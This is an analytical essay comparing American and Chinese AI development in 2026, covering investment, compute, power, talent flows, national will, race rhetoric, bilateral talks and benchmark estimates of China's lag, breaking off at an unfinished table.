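Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to one. This is probably the most quoted comparison of the two countries' spending, and it exaggerates the difference because it counts money that investors put into AI companies. It leaves out what established companies such as Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue, and much of what Chinese governments spend through state investment funds, subsidised computing centres and cheap loans.

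But counting established companies adds far more to the American total than to the Chinese one. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that analysts expected the hyperscalers to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments in AI in 2026. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a Chinese plan to invest $532 billion in computing capacity over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Hart's article is on a minor trade site, and the figure may include both public and private money. Even if the figure is right, the American hyperscalers are expected to invest more than six times that yearly amount in 2026.

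The plan's 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops leads to a similar conclusion. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for one H100, it would amount to 9.8 million H100-equivalents, several times China's present stock but only about half of what the world had bought by the end of 2025. If the planners are counting less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster, the target would amount to fewer H100-equivalents.

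Adding these kinds of spending together could count the same money more than once. If an investor puts a dollar into Anthropic, Anthropic may pay it to Amazon for computing, and Amazon may use it to buy chips. That dollar could then appear in figures for private investment, cloud revenue and capital spending.

Revenue may be the more important difference over time, because it pays for the next round of chips. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $2 for every dollar it earned, MiniMax about $6 and Z.ai nearly $12. Heavy losses are normal for young companies, but Chinese developers depend more on investors or a profitable parent company. Many also publish their model weights, which lets other companies sell access to the same models and keep the income.

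### Electricity

China is much stronger in electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. It also added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, while the United States added about 50. For comparison, Stanford's estimate for all the world's AI data centres was 29.6 gigawatts. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, but the margin is still very large.

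Cheap electricity does little to make up for expensive or scarce chips. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs around $530 million, so halving the price would save about $260 million a year on a site that cost $38 billion to build.

China's greater advantage is that it can connect a large site to the grid quickly. Epoch finds that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years, so power shortages have not yet stopped American construction. If the grid became the main limit in the United States, China could keep expanding, provided it had enough chips. Plentiful power also makes it more practical to use large numbers of less efficient chips.

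### Can governments replace private investors?

A large state or a rich Gulf monarchy could easily afford a one-gigawatt frontier data centre. Governments can also provide land, guarantee loans and promise to buy the output. The European Union plans to combine public and private money in its gigafactories.

Paying year after year would be harder. Cottier and colleagues use a depreciation rate at which hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better chips appear. A government that bought a cluster once would own a useful research facility, but the cluster would fall behind the frontier within a few years. American companies can justify replacing their chips because customers pay to use the models, and because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses. A state developer with few customers would need a larger grant each year, in competition with hospitals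 and pensions. Public money is therefore more likely to work if it supplements private revenue than if it replaces it. China does roughly this, by supporting companies that also sell to the public.

Staying fairly close to the frontier also costs far less than leading it. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, an annual rate equal to about 4 per cent of Poland's research budget. Its costs have probably risen since then. Z.ai could learn from methods that richer developers had already paid to discover, and followers can save more through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Money explains why so few companies can lead, but it does not explain why so few countries have a developer comparable to Z.ai, since dozens could have afforded its 2025 budget.

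## Do talent and education set the leaders apart?

Schmidt's second condition is talent, and a shortage of it might explain why so few countries have a company like Z.ai. Discussions of AI talent often merge three things: the few hundred people in a company who know how to train a frontier model, the many thousands who do AI research of some kind, and the schools and universities that taught both groups. A country can have good universities and plenty of researchers but nobody who has trained a frontier model.

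### How many people a frontier model takes

DeepSeek's papers list contributors by role, so researchers can count how many people did each kind of work. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) counted 197 authors on the paper for V3, a model released in December 2024. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 prepared data, and most of the rest handled business and compliance. Only 31 people appeared on all five of the company's main papers up to early 2025. OpenAI listed 265 authors for o1, a model about as capable as DeepSeek's R1.

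Many countries have 200 capable engineers, but few of those engineers have the right experience. Much of a frontier team's knowledge is tacit, learned by doing the work and hard to write down. During a long training run, for example, a model's error can suddenly jump, and the engineers must decide whether to wait or to return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the work. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 without ever returning to an earlier copy. Other developers can copy the design from its paper, but that won't teach them to recognise trouble early.

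Talent is partly a result of spending on compute, because people usually gain this experience at a company that already has a large cluster of chips. A country without such a company will struggle to train its own specialists, however good its universities are, and its best graduates have a reason to leave.

### What conference papers show

The best-known study of the wider pool is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It covers researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference, in 2019 or 2022. MacroPolo took the country of each researcher's first degree as their country of origin, then recorded where they did graduate study and where they worked. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the shares by workplace.

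| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Authors working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The American share fell between 2019 and 2022, but the number of American papers rose because the conference nearly doubled in size. Multiplying the shares by the number of papers gives the United States the equivalent of about 840 papers in 2019 and 1,120 in 2022, an increase of a third. China went from about 160 to 750. MacroPolo also examined roughly the top 2 per cent of researchers. In 2022, 28 per cent of this group came from the United States and 26 per cent from China, according to MIT Technology Review (2024), but the United States was still by far the most common place for them to work.

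China has remained strong since then. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025, followed by Google and then two other Beijing universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who analysed every accepted paper, named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs.

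These counts miss much frontier work. MacroPolo (2019) explained when it began the project that talent was one of the easier inputs to measure because leading AI research was relatively open. That research is much less open now, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most details of their best models secret. The engineers who keep large clusters running seldom write conference papers, and many NeurIPS papers have little to do with frontier models. The counts probably understate the American position because Chinese developers publish more of their methods.

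### Do Chinese researchers stay in the United States?

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. The years between included visa delays, pandemic travel bans, and criminal cases against Chinese scientists that often collapsed.

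Official figures for science and engineering as a whole are similar. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in these fields between 2017 and 2019 were living in the United States in early 2023. The figure was 86 per cent for Indians and 50 per cent for South Koreans.

Even when most researchers stay, the departures can be important. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Another also founded a start-up, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. Stay rates also leave out researchers who never came to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers now remain at home from the start, which would fit the rise in China's share between 2019 and 2022.

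### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese company that did not need American training. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 researchers named on its five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and found past or present employers and universities for 201. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American one at some point, most for a single year. The Hoover Institution (2026) published an update in June that covered two more papers and 356 authors. The share with only Chinese affiliations was almost the same, at 53.5 per cent, and 70 per cent of those who had moved between countries had ended up in China.

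These figures probably overstate the American contribution, because OpenAlex sometimes merges people who share a name. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) compared OpenAlex's records with the publications of 2,700 scholars and found that it often failed to separate namesakes. The DeepSeek data contain some unlikely careers. They place current authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and they show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States.

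Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, searched for the biographies himself. He notes that Liang earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University in China. Zegart and Johnston report that Zhenda Xie, one of the 31 regular authors, spent eight years at American institutions, but Allen found that Xie had studied entirely in China. Mistakes like this also weaken Zegart and Johnston's argument that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than people thought, because they would credit staff with the citations of other people who have the same names.

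In his own small sample, Allen looked for 31 people, mostly core contributors, and found where 22 of them had studied. Every core contributor to R1 whom he could trace had studied in China, while two people who worked on another model had doctorates from Texas and Australia. He also traced 13 of the team's academic advisers, eight of whom had earned all their degrees in China.

Four of those advisers had worked for Microsoft Research, mostly at its Asian laboratory. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, a student opinion piece in the Stanford Review, argues that a generation of Chinese researchers trained at Microsoft's laboratory in China, while others brought home tacit skills from American universities. The piece offers no data, but Allen's findings give its claim about Microsoft some support. If that claim is right, some Chinese researchers gained American know-how without ever needing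 an American visa.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in claiming that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. This is mostly true of DeepSeek, but not of Moonshot, whose founder trained in Pittsburgh. China can now produce a frontier team in at least two ways, with people trained at home or with people trained in the United States, and American policy can directly affect only the second.

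### Is strong education enough?

Doctorates are a rough measure of how many highly trained people a country's universities produce. These totals for science and engineering come from the National Science Board, and the figures per million are approximate.

| | Doctorates, 2022 | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| China | 53,400 | 40 |
| United States | 44,700 | 130 |
| India (2021) | 22,500 | 20 |
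| United Kingdom | 16,000 | 240 |
| Germany | 14,000 | 170 |
| France | 10,400 | 150 |
| South Korea | 8,600 | 170 |
| Japan | 6,500 | 50 |

China overtook the United States in annual science and engineering doctorates in 2019. ARI cites a projection of 77,000 Chinese doctorates and 40,000 American ones for 2025, but this probably exaggerates the gap. The United States had already passed 40,000 by 2022, and China's total would have needed to grow by about 13 per cent a year to reach 77,000. The totals also don't separate machine learning from less relevant fields such as geology.

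The two AI leaders produce the most doctorates, which fits Schmidt's claim. But a frontier team needs only a few hundred people, and every country in the table trains thousands of scientists a year. Britain produces the most doctorates for its size, but its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. India trains many engineers and Russia has a strong tradition in mathematics and programming, but neither has a frontier developer, and many of their best graduates work abroad. Education is therefore not enough to reach the frontier, though it may well be necessary. Both leaders have strong universities, but two countries are a small sample.

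School results matter even less. American 13- and 14-year-olds scored in the bottom third of 18 advanced economies in mathematics in 2023. The United States still leads in AI because its companies need a small number of exceptional people and can hire them from anywhere. The average quality of schooling may matter more for how well a whole workforce uses AI.

### Can immigration replace education?

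The United States already draws much of its AI talent from abroad. Students on temporary visas earned 39 per cent of American science and engineering doctorates in 2023. KrASIA reports that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China. MacroPolo puts the combined Chinese and American share at 75 per cent, which leaves about 37 per cent with first degrees from the United States, slightly fewer than from China. Simon (2026) calls this a "capture effect" and argues that policymakers in Washington overlook how much the United States gained when they ask whether it trained China's talent.

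Other countries can't easily match the United States' appeal to researchers, who came for its universities and companies. A country without a frontier developer has to offer something else. ITIF's *America's Competitive Advantage Depends on Retaining Scientific Talent* describes a C$1.7 billion Canadian programme and a €500 million European one to attract scientists. The European sum is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a week, and it is not only for AI.

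The United States has also become less welcoming to foreign students and skilled workers. In May 2025 the government announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, though President Trump later said that 600,000 Chinese students could come. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. FASEB, a federation of American biological research societies, reports that foreign enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the number of master's students from India fell by 24 per cent. The fee probably came too late to explain much of the decline. Few master's students lead frontier research, so any effect on the leading developers may take years to appear.

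Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) cites a more alarming finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the past year alone. If 100 researchers moved there in 2017, this would mean 55 a year ago and 11 now. The sudden drop could reflect the new policies, but it could also come partly from how the researchers were counted.

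Fudan's summary also describes the 89 per cent as a fall in *net* inflow (arrivals minus departures), which could drop that much even if arrivals fell by less than half. For example, if 1,000 researchers arrived each year and 500 left, the net gain would be 500. If arrivals then fell to 555 and departures stayed the same, the net gain would fall to 55, a drop of 89 per cent. On either reading, the United States still has the largest number of AI researchers.

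China is recruiting abroad and trying to keep its own experts at home. ARI describes state packages that include housing and signing bonuses of more than $400,000. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* (August 2026), a summary of a New York Times article, describes China as an increasingly attractive alternative. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Travel limits may keep some knowledge in China, but they could also deter Chinese researchers abroad from returning if they want to be free to leave again.

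### Will AI make human talent less important?

Developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so today's counts of researchers may become a poor guide to which countries lead. ARI says companies may need fewer junior engineers, which would make rare talent more valuable, or may give those engineers other useful work and get more done.

If AI did nine-tenths of the work on each research project at almost no cost and people did the rest, each researcher could complete up to ten times as many projects. A laboratory could manage with fewer people, but each would matter more, and a country with few good researchers would still be at a disadvantage. If AI also did the last tenth, a country's research capacity would depend mostly on its chips. That would favour the United States and cancel much of China's advantage in graduates.

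AI could also help countries that are behind. A model that could explain how to rescue a failing training run would give a new team some of the tacit knowledge it lacks, and if the model were open-weight, no foreign company could withdraw it. But the leading developers could keep their best models for their own research, and a new team would still need a cluster to practise on. Much depends on whether choosing good experiments is harder to automate than running them, which is not yet known.

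## What is national will, and do both governments want to win the same contest?

Schmidt's remaining condition is a willingness to win. It is easy to infer a country's will from its success or failure, so this condition explains the result only if an observer can judge that will before the result is known.

National will can reasonably mean how much a government and its public will give up for AI, and for how long. Speeches are poor evidence because they cost almost nothing. Four other signs are more useful, and an observer can check them years before a country succeeds or fails:

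- Budgets, meaning the public money a government commits and for how many years. Unless an observer compares the sum with what the government could afford, it only measures wealth, which Schmidt counted separately.
- Permits, meaning how quickly officials let companies build data centres and the power supply for them.
- Procurement, meaning whether ministries, armed forces and state companies buy AI, and from whom.
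- Costs accepted, meaning what a government sacrifices when AI conflicts with something else it wants, such as cheap electricity or contented local voters.

The sacrifices a government accepts are probably the most revealing evidence of national will, because a government that never has to choose can claim any priority it likes. Private investment, such as American companies' spending on data centres, is evidence of national will only where a government decision made it possible.

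### What the two governments have committed

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan has more than 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, but no budget, since only Congress can appropriate money. Clearer evidence of national will is the order Trump signed the same day to speed up federal permits for large data centres and their power supply. In November 2025 he ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train scientific AI on federal data, which is the closest US policy comes to pursuing knowledge supremacy. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

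The federal government has also become a customer. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These sums are small for companies with budgets in the billions.

The national government is keen to build data centres, but states and towns control many of the permits and are less willing. Many of the people who would live near the data centres don't want them. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, after years of offering tax breaks to attract them. In Pennsylvania, developers must make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and win local approval before the state will review their applications. David Edelman, a technology official under President Obama, said on the Brookings podcast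 that companies had announced many more data centres than they were on course to complete, partly because of permits.

China's 2017 plan set dates for catching up and leading in AI, but its newer policies focus more on using it. In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for AI agents and new AI devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but doesn't explain how officials would measure that rate.

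In testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that China's current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) gives priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome US-led export controls, especially in chips. Robotics is also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. That figure overstates Beijing's own commitment to AI, because the fund covers other technologies and relies heavily on local governments and private investors.

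Chinese support can also be short-lived. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that 34 per cent of subsidised industries receive support for only one year, while about a quarter receive it for more than a decade. Local governments provide most of this support, so China's will, like America's, is spread among many authorities.

China's power permits look like its strongest sign of national will, but they don't prove that officials approved the projects for AI. According to Chan, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, even more than the year before, which proves that officials can approve power projects quickly. But data centres need so little of that capacity that factories, homes and electric cars must explain most of the construction.

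The sacrifices each government accepts are harder to reconcile with its slogans. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending his government's chip policy, but if he is right, Beijing cares more about self-reliance than about reaching the frontier quickly. A government that wanted the best model as soon as possible would want its companies to buy every good chip they could get.

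Washington has a similar problem. In September Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with licensing any H200 sales to China, or with the new H-1B visa fee. Both policies can be defended, but they show that the administration also cares about other things.

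### Does Beijing want the most powerful general AI?

People who debate national will often assume that both governments want the same thing. For many Americans the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

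The best official Chinese evidence for a race to AGI depends on an ambiguous term. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, and the next month the city of Beijing issued a policy to promote it. Translators often render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the systems behind ordinary chatbots.

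Chan argues that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government, much as they did with computers and the internet, rather than to build AGI. On the Brookings podcast he called them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". CSIS similarly describes American investors as betting on the gains from frontier AI, and China as betting that models made for particular industries will bring returns sooner. Schmidt now holds a similar view. According to CSIS, he and Selina Xu argue that AGI is distracting American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses.

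Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with Chinese officials, also draws this contrast in *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025. He compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality through sudden enlightenment, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs in mines, ports, workshops and hospitals. He expects the American AI bubble to burst by 2030.

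But Di does want China to win a kind of supremacy, by having the most widely used AI. He urges Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary.

His picture of China is also flattering. He writes that its AI companies aim for profit from the start. That may be true of the industrial firms he has in mind, but it hardly fits Z.ai, which has lost heavily. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, notes in her introduction to the translation that Xi Jinping has a "no less messianic" belief that AI can fix all of China's problems. China could have an AI bubble too.

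The leading Chinese developers talk about AI differently from their government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Di treats DeepSeek as an exception to the practical approach he describes. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has described technical steps towards AGI, including systems that improve themselves. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and said that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

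These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing wants. Founders have other reasons to make them, since grand aims attract researchers and investors, and Alibaba sells the computing that large models need. Alibaba's planned spending is also modest compared with its stated aims. Chan reports that it plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But a company could build a very powerful system that its government never asked for, and the government could then decide to use it.

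In the United States, too, the commitment to AGI comes mainly from companies. Edelman pointed out that some of them were founded to build it. The Action Plan has much more on chips, power, exports and getting businesses to use AI than on AGI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Officials now say "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so their use of the term is little evidence that the government is committed to AGI.

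The hardest question is whether Beijing prefers practical uses or is making the best of having fewer chips. Chan thinks both are true. The 2017 plan is some evidence of a preference, because it called for using AI throughout the economy five years before the United States restricted chip sales. But it also called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for world leadership, so Beijing did not rule out competing at the frontier.

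Beijing currently supports many companies in robotics, chips and industrial software, which fits Chan's account better than the commission's. If it pooled China's scarce chips for one enormous training run, that would be good evidence that its aims had changed. Beijing is probably not racing towards AGI, but several of the companies it supports are trying to build it, so the government and the developers should be treated separately.

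A policy of using AI also doesn't guarantee that people use it more. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones were using generative AI. Microsoft estimated in late 2025 that 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used AI, compared with 26.3 per cent of Americans. These figures measure different things, and neither is enough to establish which country is ahead.

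### Does calling it a race make it one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race and of one side winning it. They argued that the rhetoric alone could help start a race by making governments more suspicious of each other, discouraging cooperation and encouraging developers to neglect safety.

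In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that the story of such an effort helped people who wanted lighter regulation of American companies. Edelman partly agrees. In the United States, he said, the race is more of a "rationalization of policy" than the main reason for it. But he thinks racing is more firmly built into Chinese politics and economics, so the idea is not only an American invention.

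A US president who stopped using the word "race" would still have to deal with China's real progress in AI and the security risks that come with it. Chan puts China's best models several months or more behind the American ones, and says that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Bessent says that people are already using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. A rival's progress justifies watching it and preparing defences, but doesn't by itself justify releasing a less carefully tested model.

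Whether the word does harm depends partly on what each side can gain by hurrying. Suppose each government can either be cautious or hurry. The invented numbers below show how much each government values the results.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Hurry | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be cautious, caution is worth 4p on average and hurrying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. A government that puts the probability at 80 per cent should be cautious, but if talk of a race lowers its estimate to 50 per cent, it should hurry. If its rival reasons the same way, both hurry and get 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning applies most strongly to it.

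If getting ahead of a cautious rival is worth 5 rather than 3, hurrying is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any probability p. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides would need an agreement that each could check, or some penalty for hurrying, because better language would not solve it.

Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter and Schmidt's argument that a lead of a few months could keep growing both imply a prize of this second kind. If a lead is worth less than they think, or if hurrying raises the risk of an accident that harms both countries, the situation is closer to the stag hunt. Disagreements about the word "race" are often about how much a lead is worth.

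### Talks and proposals to slow down in 2026

The two governments talked about AI more in 2026 while continuing to describe each other as competitors. Accounts of the first summit, in Beijing in May, differ. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from misusing advanced models. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported an agreement on shared guardrails. But neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its official summary, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The delegations evidently discussed AI, but neither side was ready to make a public commitment.

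Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported a different reason to talk: some former US officials thought Washington could learn about China's advances and weaknesses from safety talks. On that view, a government can join the talks to compete better.

The US and China held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US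 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, explaining the plans on 10 November, expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. It adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

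The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions" but at others only to major operations, which would leave much more room for autonomous weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

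These agreements require little sacrifice from either government, so they show little will to restrain AI. A hotline and an exchange of testing methods could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither limits the size of the models a country may train or how soon it may train them.

Some company leaders have been more open to slowing down. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace would be better but require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He preferred to deny China chips so that the leading American developers could agree on a pace among themselves.

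Even an agreement among American companies faces legal obstacles. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal pact between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for an exemption.

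An agreement between the two countries would also need a way to detect cheating. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the sites or to records from the chips, which both governments now treat as matters of national security.

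## How far behind the United States is China?

Careful sources in 2026 placed China anywhere from almost level with the United States to eight months behind, even though anyone with access to a model can test it. They disagreed partly because some measured which model people prefer, while others measured which model can do harder work. On demanding tests, the best Chinese models that outsiders could try were mostly four to eight months behind the best American ones.

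### Which answers do people prefer?

The claim that the two countries are level usually rests on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Index described the gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. The percentage comes from a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question. The lead was 39 points, on ratings of roughly 1,450.

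The leaderboard turns votes into ratings much as chess federations do with games. If one model leads another by d points, the chance that a voter prefers it is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39, this means voters would choose the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The 2.7 per cent lead means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6 per cent.

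A 56 per cent win rate is still a narrow lead. But the leaderboard, though a good guide to which chatbot people will like, is a poor guide to which model can do the most difficult work. Voters mostly ask everyday questions that several models can answer well, and few voters could check a long proof or a large program.

China Daily also reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15 per cent earlier in the year to 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent by October. These percentages don't show how many months behind China is, because a 3 per cent gap could take a month or a year to close, depending on how quickly scores are rising. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper the gap was two to three months, but this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

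### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with checkable answers, into a single index. The index adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

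That average mostly reflects models released before 2026. Since January, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but this figure compares kinds of model rather than countries, so it doesn't prove that China's gap fell from seven months to four.

The estimated gap depends on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. The American frontier therefore passed K2.6's level somewhere between those two releases, which puts the gap at eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. K2.6's score is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score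 of GPT-5.5, a much stronger American model released the same week. Some of that uncertainty would move all the scores together and leave their order unchanged, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### How the US government measures the gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported in May that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit tests of different difficulty.

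1. Each model attempts tasks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI gives all of them the same kind of tools and the same budgets.
2. CAISI assumes that each model has a hidden ability, θ, and each task a hidden difficulty, δ.
3. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a full unit better succeeds 73 per cent of the time.
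4. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. Each domain counts equally, as does each benchmark within a domain, so a subject with many tests can't dominate.
5. CAISI converts the abilities into points, fits a line through each country's successive best models, and compares the dates at which the two lines reach the same height.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead therefore means about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). The May report's rounder rule, three times the odds for every 200 points, gives about 12. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true figure probably lies between 11 and 18.

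The same ratio can produce a much larger gap in success rates on hard tasks than on easy ones. If V4 Pro solves a task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99 per cent of the time, a difference few users would notice. If V4 Pro solves a task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61 per cent of the time.

CAISI's individual results show the same pattern.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
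|---|---|---|
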